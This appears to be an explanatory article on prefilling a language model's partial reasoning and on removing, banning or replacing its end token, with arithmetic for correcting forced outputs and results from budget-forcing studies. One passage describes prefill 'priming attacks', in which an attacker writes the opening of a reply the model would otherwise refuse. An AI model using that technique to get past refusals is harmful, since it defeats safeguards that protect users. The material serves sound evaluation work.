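# Prefilled partial reasoning: testing a language model by making it continue from a fixed prefix with the end token removed

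## How a language model writes, reasons and stops

Prefilled partial reasoning is a way of testing a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An evaluator writes the opening of the model's reasoning, leaves out the special symbol that would mark the text as finished, and lets the model continue. The evaluator then studies whether the model keeps to the structure it was given and whether it recovers from a bad start or builds on it. Sometimes the model reaches an answer it would not otherwise have given. The method relies on language models producing text one small piece at a time.

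### Tokens and probabilities

A language model works on tokens, not on letters or words. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into pieces, each a whole word, part of a word or a single character, and replaces each piece with a number. Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from a procedure called byte-pair encoding. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates it with the string abcababc. The most common neighbouring pair is ab, so the procedure replaces it with a new symbol, d, and the string becomes dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, which the procedure replaces with e, shortening the string to ede, three symbols instead of eight. When the procedure runs on a large body of text, most common words end up with a single token each. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b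 Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025). Some of these tokens stand for no text and only mark where the parts of a conversation begin and end.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary: how likely that token is to come next. The software around the model picks one, either the likeliest or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole text of $T$ tokens as a product of these single steps:

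$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Each factor depends only on the earlier tokens, not on who wrote them. At each step, the model receives its own earlier output as context, in the same form as the user's question. If an evaluator inserts the same ten tokens the model would have written, every later probability stays the same, apart from rounding in the hardware. This is why a model continues inserted text as it would its own.

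Inserted text rarely matches that closely, though. Text is on-policy if the tested model produced it itself in the situation at hand, and off-policy if someone else wrote or altered it. (Lambert notes that people who train models often use "on-policy" more loosely, for anything that some version of the same model generated.) Off-policy text isn't labeled as such, but the model may assign its wording a low probability, and this affects what the model writes next.

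G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the effect using entropy, which is near zero when the model puts almost all its probability on one token and grows as the probability spreads over many. Across several model families, entropy was three to four times lower when a model was processing its own text. In their cleanest comparison, they gave five chat models their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, and every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was roughly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and largest at about 70 billion. A base model, which has been trained only to predict text and not to act as an assistant, showed no such gap.

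The same work also shows that whether text is off-policy depends on the context as well as on who wrote it. G. and Lindsey took the words "Haggis is", which the model had produced when asked to describe haggis, and placed them at the start of its reply to a different request, to think of a food. Entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than when the same words followed the request about haggis. So the model continues inserted text by the same mechanism as its own, but the result may still differ from what it would write without the insertion.

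### A conversation as one string

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens, although the chat looks like an exchange of separate messages. A chat template converts the list of messages into that sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the manual for a widely used software library that runs open models, says that chat models, like base models, "continue a sequence of tokens".

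Suppose a user asks which is bigger, the moon or the sun, and the model answers "The sun." The template places the question between special tokens that open and close the user's turn, then places the answer between special tokens that open and close the assistant's turn. Before the model has replied, the string ends with the token that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Hugging Face warns that if the software leaves out that token, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

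Earlier formats put ordinary words such as "human" and "assistant" in front of each message instead of special tokens. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, explains that the format changed because those words also appear in normal prose, where the model could mistake them for the start of a turn. Special tokens avoid this confusion because they never occur in the text used for the first stage of training.

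Templates differ between models, even when the models share a base. Hugging Face compares two chat models trained from the same base model, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which use different markers. It warns that chat models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. If an evaluator assembles a string by hand and uses the wrong markers, the model can behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the question under test.

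### Reasoning is text too

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem step by step before it answers. At first, people got models to write one by adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Reasoning models write one by default because their developers trained them to, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. These chains can be very long. OpenAI reports that the smaller gpt-oss model averages more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

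Special tokens separate the reasoning from the answer. The gpt-oss models write their reasoning in one "channel", named analysis, and the answer for the user in another, named final. Many other models put the reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, and the closing marker is the end-of-thinking token. The programmer Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, points out that only the markers are special, and that the words between them come from the same vocabulary and the same next-token procedure as the answer. When the reasoning marker appears, the surrounding software sends the text after it to a separate stream, and most companies hide that stream or show only a summary.

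The reasoning block is only text between markers, so anyone who can edit the string can control the block. Ronacher describes a program for running DeepSeek's models that switches reasoning off by writing the closing marker at the start of the model's turn, which ends the block before the model writes any reasoning. To switch reasoning on, the program writes the opening marker instead.

Reasoning from earlier turns is usually removed from the conversation before the next turn starts. OpenAI, for example, instructs developers to do this for gpt-oss. An evaluator who wants the model to continue a piece of reasoning therefore has to put it in the current turn, in a reasoning block that is still open.

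### Stopping is a prediction

A language model's vocabulary includes an end token, and at every step the model gives this token a probability, as it does every other token. When the software draws the end token, it stops generating text. The model has no separate mechanism for deciding when to stop. In chat models, the end token is usually the marker that closes the assistant's turn; otherwise it is an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a whole text.

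*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) contains a short proof that makes this precise. Let $q_t$ be the probability of the end token at step $t$, given the prompt and everything written so far. Generation is then equivalent to a process that first stops with probability $q_t$ or goes on with probability $1-q_t$, and in the second case draws an ordinary token. The probability that the model gets through $n$ steps without stopping is

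$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-q_t)$$

Even a small chance of stopping at each step adds up. If $q_t$ were 0.01 at every step, only about 37% of outputs would get past 100 tokens. In practice $q_t$ varies widely. It is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and high once the model has answered a short question.

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows that the end token's probability after some text is also the probability that the whole output is exactly that text, given that it begins with it. If 90 of every 100 replies that begin "The sun." end there, the end token has probability 0.9 at that point. An evaluator who makes the model continue is asking for a longer reply, which the model gives in only 10 of every 100 replies with that opening.

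Models learn where to stop from examples. Lambert's book includes a small exercise that trains a base model with 1 billion parameters on questions with written answers. Before training, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and writes garbled role markers. After a few hundred steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and ends each answer with the end token.

A reasoning model predicts an end-of-thinking token to close its reasoning and move on to the answer, and an end token to close the whole output. The software may also cut the output off at a preset limit, such as the cap of 128 new tokens in one of Hugging Face's examples. An evaluator who counts this cutoff as a stop by the model will get the stopping rate wrong.

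### Writing the start of the model's output

A prefill, or prefix, is text that the evaluator places at the start of the model's output. The text the model then adds is the continuation. (Engineers also use "prefill" for the stage in which the hardware processes a prompt.) Suppose the user asks for a plan for a small herb garden, and the evaluator starts the assistant's turn with "1. Choose a spot that gets six hours of sun. 2." The model will very probably write a second step and then a third, because the most likely text after the start of a numbered list is more of the list.

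Prefilling works only if the model's turn stays open. A chat template normally puts an end token after every message, which would mark the prefilled reasoning as a finished reply. Hugging Face's library has a prefill setting that removes the end token from the last message so that the model continues it. Evaluators can also manipulate the end token during generation, but that is a separate operation with its own effects.

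The effect of a prefill on a reasoning model depends on where the prefill is placed. In Hugging Face's library, text placed in the answer closes the reasoning block before generation starts, so the model can no longer reason inside it. Text placed in the reasoning field leaves the block open. In the manual's example, the user asks for an explanation of 1+1, the prefill begins the reasoning with a remark that the user wants a simple addition, and the model continues from that remark. "Partial reasoning" means a prefill of this kind, which supplies the first part of a chain of thought and leaves the block open.

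*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) groups together three kinds of inserted text: reasoning cut off mid-sentence, roughly the first 25 words of an answer, and a complete earlier reply in the conversation. An invented earlier reply is already complete, so the model responds after it instead of continuing it. Such a reply can still influence the model, but it is not a prefill in the sense used above.

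Evaluators should score only the text that the model adds after the prefill. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours for testing detection methods, includes a prefilling tool that returns the prefill and the model's text joined together. Scoring the joined text for correct numbering, for example, would credit the model with numbering that the evaluator wrote.

Some models don't allow prefills. Anthropic once offered them only with extended thinking off. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude models from version 4.6 on reject any request that ends in a partly written assistant message, though earlier models still accept such requests. Evaluators outside the companies can therefore apply the method most easily to models with downloadable weights, because they control the whole string.

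### What a model can do and what it does

In *6th December 2023*, the programmer Willison (2023) relays Anthropic's test of Claude 2.1, which could take in about 500 pages of text but did badly when a question depended on one sentence buried in them. When Anthropic began the model's answer with a line introducing the most relevant sentence in the context, the score on the same evaluation rose from 27% to 98%. The Decoder, a news site, attributed the low score to the model's reluctance to answer from one sentence, especially when that sentence looked out of place in the document.

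Claude 2.1 scored 98% with elicitation, which means bringing out what a model can do with the right help, and 27% unaided. The 98% shows that the model could find the sentence, and this is the kind of figure needed to study hidden abilities. The 27% is the better guide to how the product would have behaved for a user who typed the plain question.

The probabilities show why one cannot stand in for the other. Write $x$ for the prompt, $r$ for an opening stretch of reasoning and $a$ for everything that comes after it:

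$$P(r,a\mid x)=P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r)$$

Prefilling fixes $r$, so the test measures only the second factor. It doesn't measure the first, which is how often the model would open with $r$ by itself. If an evaluator writes an opening that the model would produce once in a million attempts, the continuation may be entirely reliable and still show behavior that almost never occurs in use.

Developers used prefills early on to control the format of a model's output. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, a guide from the time of Claude 2.1, recommended starting the answer with a single curly bracket to get only JSON, a data format that other programs can read. Researchers also used prefills to test whether a written chain of thought affects the answer, for instance by cutting the chain short and making the model answer from what was left. Prefilling entered safety testing as a form of attack,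 which Wang and colleagues trace back to the "priming attacks" that Vega and colleagues described in 2023, in which an attacker writes the first words of a reply that the model would normally refuse to give.

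## Removing, banning and replacing the end token

An evaluator can leave out the end token after the prefill, block the model from producing it, or replace a stopping token with other words. People describe all three as making the model continue, but only the first lets the model stop where it otherwise would.

### The same string under each operation

Suppose a user asks whether the moon or the sun is bigger, and the evaluator opens the model's reasoning with "The sun is far wider." Removing the end token means leaving out the one that the chat template would otherwise add after this sentence. In Hugging Face's library, the continue_final_message option does this, so the model's input ends with the full stop after "wider".

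The model then computes its next-token probabilities, and a stopping token may still be the most likely. The question is easy and the prefill nearly answers it, so the model may well write the end-of-thinking token immediately and answer "The sun." If the prefill were in the answer instead of the reasoning, the model might produce the end token immediately and add nothing. An empty continuation is a valid result, and an evaluator who discards such runs, or resamples until the model writes more, ends up with outputs the model rarely gives.

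To ban the end token, the evaluator sets its probability to zero, either at every step or for a fixed number of steps. In the same example, the model can still close its reasoning and answer "The sun." Normally it would stop there, but under the ban it has to add something, perhaps "Its diameter is about 400 times the moon's", and then keep writing. To keep the model in its reasoning, the evaluator also has to ban the end-of-thinking token, which is a different token.

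vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, has a setting called min_tokens that works as a temporary ban: the model can't produce the end token until it has written a given number of tokens. Another setting, ignore_eos, sounds similar but does something else. The model may produce the end token, and the software simply goes on generating after it. No probability has changed, so everything before the first end token is what the model would have written anyway, and an evaluator can recover the natural output by cutting the text there.

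Replacement usually applies to the end-of-thinking token. When the model generates this token, the software replaces it with a cue such as "Wait" and lets the model carry on. The reasoning might then read "The sun is far wider. Wait", so the model has to continue from a word of doubt that it didn't generate. Budget forcing uses this method to lengthen reasoning, and shortens reasoning by inserting the end-of-thinking token early. matteoserva (2025), a contributor to the program llama.cpp, gave the example of enforcing a time limit by stopping the model partway through its thinking, appending the closing marker and having it answer from there.

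### The arithmetic of a ban

Let $q$ be the end token's probability at some step and $p(v)$ the probability of any other token $v$. The model arrives at these figures by giving every token a score, exponentiating the scores and dividing each by their sum. A ban sets the end token's score to minus infinity, so it contributes nothing to the sum, which shrinks by the factor $1-q$. Every other token's probability therefore becomes

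$$p'(v)=\frac{p(v)}{1-q}$$

Banning the end token preserves the order of the other tokens and the ratios between their probabilities. It changes those probabilities most where the model was most likely to stop. If the end token's probability $q$ is 0.02, as it might be in the middle of an explanation, the ban raises the other probabilities by only about 2%. If $q$ is 0.98, the ban multiplies them by 50, so a token that had a probability of 0.01 now has 0.5.

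The same division, step after step, connects a forced continuation with the model's own behavior. Write $q_t$ for the end token's probability just before the $t$-th token of the continuation $y_1,\dots,y_n$. Then

$$P_{\text{natural}}(y_1,\dots,y_n)=P_{\text{forced}}(y_1,\dots,y_n)\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-q_t)$$

The left side is the probability that the model would write these $n$ tokens next if it started from the same prefill with the end token allowed. In this example with invented numbers, the model has answered "The sun." and banning the end token makes it continue.

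| Text so far | End token, $q_t$ | Next token | Natural probability | Under the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sun. | 0.98 | Definitely | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| The sun. Definitely | 0.10 | . | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| The sun. Definitely. | 0.96 | It | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Under the ban, the model writes these three tokens with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, or in more than one run in five. The product of the $1-q_t$ is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.00072. Multiplying the two gives the natural probability, 0.000162, or about one run in 6,200. An evaluator who saw only the forced runs would wrongly conclude that the model often writes these tokens naturally.

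The product measures how far the evaluator has moved the model from its own behavior. It is 1 if the ban had no effect and approaches 0 as the ban blocks more stops, or more probable ones. Length is a poor substitute, because two hundred tokens in the middle of a long derivation can have a product close to 1, while a single token forced after a complete answer can have a product of 0.02. In the table, nearly all of the drop below 1 comes from the two points where a sentence had ended. The product covers only the text after the prefill. The probability that the model would have written the prefill itself is a separate factor.

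The average of this product over many forced continuations of length $n$ equals the model's natural probability of generating at least $n$ tokens. Multiplying each continuation's forced probability by its product gives its natural probability, and these natural probabilities sum to the probability of reaching length $n$. An evaluator can therefore weight each forced run by its product to estimate what the model's naturally long outputs look like. A few runs with large products will dominate the estimate, so it needs many samples when the model is very likely to stop early.

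The evaluator needs $q_t$ at each step to use any of this. vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* lists a setting that returns the log probability of chosen tokens, which can include the end token, at every position. These values must be computed before the ban is applied, because the ban sets the end token's probability to zero.

Many systems sample from only part of the vocabulary. In nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95, the software keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough of them to make up at least 95% of the probability. If the end token has a probability of 0.98, it is the only token left, and the model stops in every run. The effective $q$ is then 1, the product is 0, and no continuation from that point is natural under those settings. If a program trims the list before it bans the end token, it has nothing left to draw. An evaluator can be trimming without having chosen to,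 because vLLM by default uses the sampling settings that the model's developer recommends, if the developer has published them.

Replacement goes further than a ban because the evaluator also chooses the next word. If the end-of-thinking token has a probability of 0.98 at the end of some reasoning and "Wait" has 0.0005, then only leaving the prefill open keeps "Wait" at 0.0005, while banning the end-of-thinking token raises it to 0.025. With replacement, "Wait" appears whenever the model draws either "Wait" or the end-of-thinking token, which is 98.05% of the time. The factor that converts this back to the natural probability is 0.0005 divided by 0.9805, or about 0.0005, compared with 0.02 for the ban. By this measure, one replacement departs about 40 times as far from the model's normal behavior as one banned step, and each further "Wait" multiplies the correction by its own factor.

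### Faults in the string and the settings

The most common mistake with a prefill is probably to send it as a finished message. vLLM's chat interface has the same continue_final_message option as Hugging Face's library, but it is off by default, and the option that opens a new assistant turn is on. If an evaluator ends the list of messages with a partial assistant message and keeps these defaults, vLLM closes that turn and opens a new one. The model then treats the prefill as an earlier reply and writes a new reply after it. The new text often looks like a plausible continuation, and the software raises no error.

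Hugging Face's text-generation pipeline has the opposite default. If the last message is from the assistant, the pipeline treats it as a prefill and continues it. So given the same list of messages, one program can continue the last message while another treats it as a completed reply.

Software between the evaluator and the model can also change the request. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes one such change in a framework for building AI agents. Newer Claude models don't accept prefills, and conversations that ended with an assistant message had been failing silently, so Agno now adds a user message at the end. This keeps applications running, but it would ruin a prefill experiment because the model would be answering a user message that the evaluator never wrote.

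The remedy is to inspect the exact text that the template produced, which vLLM can return along with the token IDs. It should end with the last token of the prefill, with no end token, closing reasoning marker or new turn after it.

Some models also expect a special token at the start of a sequence, which chat templates already include. Hugging Face warns that adding special tokens again after applying the template often duplicates them and hurts performance. This mistake is easy to make in vLLM because its completion interface adds the start token by default, while its chat interface doesn't. An evaluator who builds the string from a template and sends it to the completion interface has to turn this default off.

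A ban can fail because the evaluator banned the wrong token. Many chat models have one token that ends a turn and another that ends a whole text. An automated answer in the vLLM forum thread *How to custom end token?* lists one of each as stopping points. If the model gives the end-of-turn token a probability of 0.98 and the end-of-text token 0.01, banning only the end-of-turn token raises the end-of-text token's probability to 0.5, and half the runs end anyway. If the software doesn't recognize the end-of-text token as a stop, those runs continue, and the model keeps writing after what it has read as the end of a document. vLLM's minimum-length setting applies to the standard end token and any others the evaluator lists as stop tokens, so listing them all prevents both problems.

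The same arithmetic explains why forced text often runs on into an invented user turn. In a chat model's training conversations, a user's message commonly follows an assistant's. When the evaluator bans the end token after a finished answer, even a small probability on the marker that opens the user's turn can grow fiftyfold. With ignore_eos, a user turn is even more likely, because the model has already closed its own turn and a user's turn normally comes next. The model then generates a question and may go on to answer it.

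An invented question can be hard to spot in output from SGLang, another program for running open models, which removes special tokens from the text by default. Without the marker of a new turn, the question reads like part of the assistant's own text, as though the model had started to question itself. An evaluator counting signs of self-doubt in forced reasoning would count it by mistake. Keeping special tokens visible and cutting the output at the first marker of a new turn avoids the problem.

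A limit on reasoning length, like a ban, can fail without warning. In *thinking_token_budget silently ignored when passed via extra_args in vLLM 0.18.0*, another thread on that forum, an automated answer confirms that this version accepted the setting for maximum reasoning length but ignored it. Later versions enforce it. One way to check whether a version enforces the limit is to set it to ten tokens and count the reasoning tokens returned.

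DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* gives "stop" as the reason an output ended both when the model ends by itself and when it hits a stop sequence that the evaluator supplied. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model ends its turn naturally should therefore not set stop sequences in the same run.

### A prefill that ends inside a token

A prefill can also distort the next prediction if it ends partway through what would have been a single token. Tokenizers cut a given text in one fixed way, and the model is trained only on text cut that way, so the tokens at the end of such a prefill were almost never followed by the obvious continuation in training. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, call this the partial token problem.

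Ending a prefix partway through a word can distort the model's prediction of the next letter. In the phrase "natural language processin", the missing letter is plainly g. The tokenizer has a single token for "processing", but it splits the unfinished word into "process" and "in". Those two tokens were never followed by a g in the training data, because the tokenizer would have used the single token, so they count as evidence against the g. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 gave the letter a probability of only 0.002, and the whole phrase was about 30 million times less likely when split this way than when split normally.

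Xu and colleagues looked for places where even a careful person might end a prompt inside a token. In Chinese, which puts no spaces between words, 14% to 25% of word boundaries fell inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. German had fewer such cases for most tokenizers, but they occur in compounds such as *Eigelb* (egg yolk), which consists of *Ei* and *gelb* but is split elsewhere by the tokenizer. In program code, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fell inside a token for every tokenizer except the one used by Google's Gemma models.

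For the main experiment, they asked models to repeat a sentence or a piece of code and supplied the first part of the repetition. In one condition, the supplied part ended at a word or punctuation boundary that lay inside a token. In the other, they shortened it to the previous token boundary. The task is trivial, and the correct continuation is never in doubt. These are the percentages of correct continuations for Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, including two remedies applied to the prefix that ended inside a token:

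| Material | Ends at a token boundary | Ends inside a token | With token healing | With ByteSampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 94 | 15 | 99 | 100 |
| German | 89 | 16 | 83 | 100 |
| Code | 88 | 5 | 94 | 100 |

Xu and colleagues found that accuracy fell by at least 60 percentage points in every model they tested. Larger models did no better than small ones and often did worse. They suspect that larger models have learned more thoroughly how their tokenizer splits text, and therefore give the missing piece an even lower probability of coming next.

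Token healing removes the last token of the prefix and has the model generate that stretch again, requiring the new text to begin with the removed characters. It works when one token is the right amount to remove, but the software has no way to determine this in advance. ByteSampler considers every token sequence that could cover the prefix and uses the model to choose among them. On average, it needed only about one extra model run per prompt.

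Xu and colleagues note that the problem mostly doesn't arise in ordinary chat, because special tokens separate the user's message from the reply. With a prefill, nothing separates the evaluator's text from the model's, so the problem can occur. English prose is usually safe if the prefill ends with a complete word and no space after it. Tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows, so a trailing space is itself a partial token. When Anthropic still offered prefills widely, it returned an error for any that ended in a space.

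Other common prefills are less safe. A single curly bracket, which Anthropic once recommended for getting JSON, would be affected in any tokenizer that merges the bracket with the quotation mark after it. The risk is greatest when an evaluator cuts a chain of thought after a fixed number of characters to see whether the model recovers, because the cut can split a token. After such splits, the models in the experiment added a stray space, skipped a character or chose another word with the same meaning. An evaluator could easily attribute these slips to the content of the reasoning. Cutting at the boundaries of the tokens the model produced avoids the problem, and takes no extra work if the evaluator has saved the token numbers along with the text.

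### Which interfaces accepted partial reasoning in late 2026

For open-weight models, the most direct route is Hugging Face's library, which lets the evaluator name the field to continue, such as the one that holds the reasoning. The library raises an error if the message lacks that field or the template doesn't use it. vLLM has an equivalent option, but it doesn't let the evaluator choose the field. To continue partial reasoning in vLLM, an evaluator can build the string with Hugging Face's library and send it to vLLM's completion interface. In 2025, matteoserva added prefilling for both the answer and the thinking to llama.cpp.

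Among the companies that serve their own models, DeepSeek had the clearest support for prefilled reasoning. A test version of its interface lets the developer supply the start of the answer, and a separate field takes text "as the input for the CoT [chain of thought] in the last assistant message". The field's entry in DeepSeek's reference doesn't specify whether the model then adds to that reasoning or treats it as complete, so an evaluator should check whether new reasoning comes back. The interface can also return the log probabilities of up to 20 likely tokens at each position, in both the reasoning and the answer. A comment in the example code of DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* notes that the interface ignores reasoning placed in an earlier turn, so a prefix put there would not affect the output.

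Other Chinese providers support continuing a model's answer but not its reasoning. Moonshot AI's Kimi models have a "partial mode" in which the model continues from a given opening. If an output breaks off while the model is still thinking, however, there is no answer text to continue, and the model starts again from scratch. Alibaba Cloud's *Partial mode*, updated in February 2026, describes a similar feature for the Qwen models, which is unavailable for any model in thinking mode.

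According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, its newest models return an error if a developer prefills an answer or tries to switch thinking off. Developers can send the model's earlier thinking back to it, but only in signed blocks. If the developer has since edited the instructions or an earlier message, the signature no longer matches and the request fails. The blocks are also encrypted and work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. Anthropic says these restrictions are meant to keep leaked transcripts from exposing the reasoning inside them, and to stop people who copy a model by training on its outputs from using harvested transcripts in a new account. As a side effect, outside evaluators can't write or alter any of Claude's reasoning.

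Anthropic was retiring older Claude models that accepted answer prefills. Its *Claude Platform release notes* set the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for November 30, 2026, and warn that prefills written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can fail on its successor. Third-party documentation is not always current. LiteLLM, a tool that gives many providers a common interface, lists Anthropic as supporting prefills alongside DeepSeek and Mistral in *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*.

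OpenAI can return a model's reasoning to developers in encrypted form, so an evaluator can't edit it either. Its interface has accepted requests that end with an assistant message, but users found that the model tends to begin a new message instead of finishing the old one. In *Continuation of model response with hardcoded previous session*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer gave GPT-5 half a sentence about where monkeys live to finish, and reported that this didn't work as intended. Google's *Thought signatures* describes the signatures that Gemini models use to carry reasoning from one step to the next. Developers have to pass these signatures back during tool use.

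### An opening tag in the answer is not a reasoning block

Evaluators who can't write to the reasoning field may instead start the visible answer with an opening thinking tag followed by the partial reasoning. The model isn't continuing its native reasoning in this case, though its output may well look like a chain of thought.

The opening tag in a model's reasoning format is often a single special token that the model has been trained to associate with reasoning. Depending on the provider's software, the same characters typed into a message can reach the model as several ordinary tokens, for punctuation and a word, without that trained association.

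The imitation block is also in a different position. Hugging Face's library closes the native reasoning block before an answer prefill, so the string contains a finished block, possibly empty, followed by a second opening tag inside the answer. If the native block contains reasoning, the model may have already solved the problem there, which could explain why it ignores a mistake planted in the imitation block.

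Finally, when a test uses a typed tag, the surrounding software treats the text as part of the answer, so the user sees it and a limit on reasoning length may not apply. The model has also learned what belongs in an answer that users will read, and may write more carefully or politely there than in its reasoning. An evaluator should therefore report a test with a typed tag as a prefill of the answer.

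## What models write when they are kept from stopping

When an evaluator prevents a model from stopping, the software keeps drawing tokens and the model keeps writing. The new text often reads like careful checking, and it may be further work on a problem the model had left too early. But the model may also be following a familiar pattern, checking a solution after giving it, only because it could not stop. Researchers have mostly studied this through budget forcing, which replaces the end-of-thinking token with a cue such as "Wait".

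### How budget forcing began

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues introduced budget forcing in *s1* in January 2025, when many groups were trying to reproduce the long reasoning of OpenAI's o1. They trained an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for 26 minutes on 1,000 questions, each with a chain of thought from one of Google's Gemini models. They then used budget forcing both to lengthen and to shorten the reasoning of the resulting model, s1-32B.

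In one example, the model has to count the r's in "raspberry". It goes through the letters, counts two and would stop there. After "Wait" is inserted, it rereads the question, counts three and gives that as its answer.

Budget forcing raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME competition from 50.0% to 56.7%. AIME has only 30 problems, so this is a gain of two. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the score rose from 92.6% to 93.0%, or two more correct answers out of 500. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 56.6% to 59.6%, or six more out of 198. The AIME score leveled off at six forced continuations, and Muennighoff and colleagues warn that blocking the end token too often can send the model into repetitive loops.

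"s1: Simple test-time scaling" defines a method's performance as its highest accuracy at any of the reasoning lengths tried. With 30 problems, that rule favors whichever setting scored well by chance. The original chat model also answered each question up to 64 times, but its majority answers never reached the accuracy of s1-32B. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forcing, because the two models were trained differently.

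### Room to finish

The graphs in *s1* show accuracy climbing with the number of reasoning tokens. Budget forcing controls that number by cutting the reasoning short or by adding "Wait" to extend it. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, asked which of the two produces the climb. Cutting the reasoning short lowered accuracy in all four models that Wu could test this way, including two with no training on long chains of thought. Adding "Wait" produced no steady improvement. So most of the climb comes from the low-token end of the graphs, where the software made the model answer before it had finished reasoning.

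The effect of forcing a model to continue is easy to confuse with the effect of giving it more room to finish. In *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on part of the *s1* data, let it reason for 256 tokens at a time and added "Wait" between the steps. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose with the number of steps. The rise can't be credited to forcing alone, because with a single step 75% of the responses had run into the token limit. In those cases "Wait" interrupted a model that was still working, and the next step gave it room to go on. The same model was most accurate when it could write up to 32,000 tokens with no forcing.

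In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) measured how much missing answers can lower a model's score. Qwen3.5-4B scored 4% on GPQA with a limit of about 4,100 tokens per question, because nearly every run was still reasoning when it reached the limit. It scored 60% when the software instead closed the reasoning at 4,096 tokens and let the model write a short answer. At about 32,800 tokens, it scored 78% with the plain limit and 77% with the forced answer. Comparing forced and unforced runs at equal token counts is therefore fair only if both have the chance to state an answer.

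### Repetition

If forced text is filler, much of it should repeat what the model has already written. Wu checked this on AIME 2024 by adding "Wait" twice to each response and comparing the last response with the one before it. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Accuracy at first stop | Accuracy after second "Wait" | Answer unchanged by second "Wait" | Response repeated word for word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
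| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3 | 30.0 | 98.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3 | 15.6 | 87.8 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6 | 18.9 | 82.0 | 1.1 |
| r1-distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8 | 77.8 | 97.8 | 55.6 |

DeepSeek-V3 mostly copied its earlier text. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model almost never copied word for word, but it kept its answer four times out of five, and Wu read the responses and found that many were only slightly reworded. So a check for exact repetition finds only part of the filler. The opening words don't identify filler either, since a model may begin with "let's carefully re-check this" and then reproduce its first solution.

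Wu's procedure may exaggerate the copying. It added "Wait" when the model was about to end its response and sent the whole conversation back to the model, which usually had a complete solution to copy. Budget forcing in a reasoning model acts earlier, before the model has written its answer for the user. Even so, the reasoning model r1-distill-Qwen-32B repeated itself word for word more than half the time.

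A model's growing confidence in its answer is not good evidence that it is still reasoning. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025) paused long chains of thought every 1,000 tokens, had the model write a final answer and recorded the probability of that answer's least likely token. On average, this probability started between 0.2 and 0.4 and rose toward 1 as the reasoning got longer. The number of correct answers stopped rising much earlier, at around 10,000 tokens for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that was distilled, meaning it learned to reason by training on a larger model's chains of thought. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that the later tokens mostly reinforce an answer the chain already contains.

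### Right answers overturned and wrong answers repaired

An unchanged score can hide many changed answers. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy at its first stop, $c$ the chance that forcing overturns a right answer, and $f$ the chance that it repairs a wrong one. Accuracy after forcing is

$$a(1-c)+(1-a)f$$

Forcing a model to continue improves its accuracy only if $(1-a)f > ac$, where $a$ is its accuracy before forcing, $f$ is the fraction of wrong answers that forcing corrects, and $c$ is the fraction of right answers that forcing makes wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time has nine right answers for every wrong one, so $f$ must be more than nine times $c$.

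If the forced text were a fresh attempt, independent of the first, a model that solves a given problem with probability $p$ would go from right to wrong with probability $p(1-p)$, and from wrong to right with the same probability. On average, corrections and new errors would be equally common. A clear excess of corrections therefore suggests that the model is using the extra text to find errors, while an excess of new errors means that the forced text is worse than starting again.

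Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, added one new token to the vocabulary of three distilled DeepSeek models and used it in place of "Wait". They used reinforcement learning to adjust only the numbers that represent this token inside the model. With up to three forced continuations, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 78.1% on GSM8K without forcing, 80.1% with "Wait" and 83.7% with the learned token. With the learned token, about 7% of runs went from wrong to right and 2% went from right to wrong. Forcing therefore corrected roughly a third of the wrong answers and overturned about 3% of the right ones, a gap that fresh attempts wouldn't produce.

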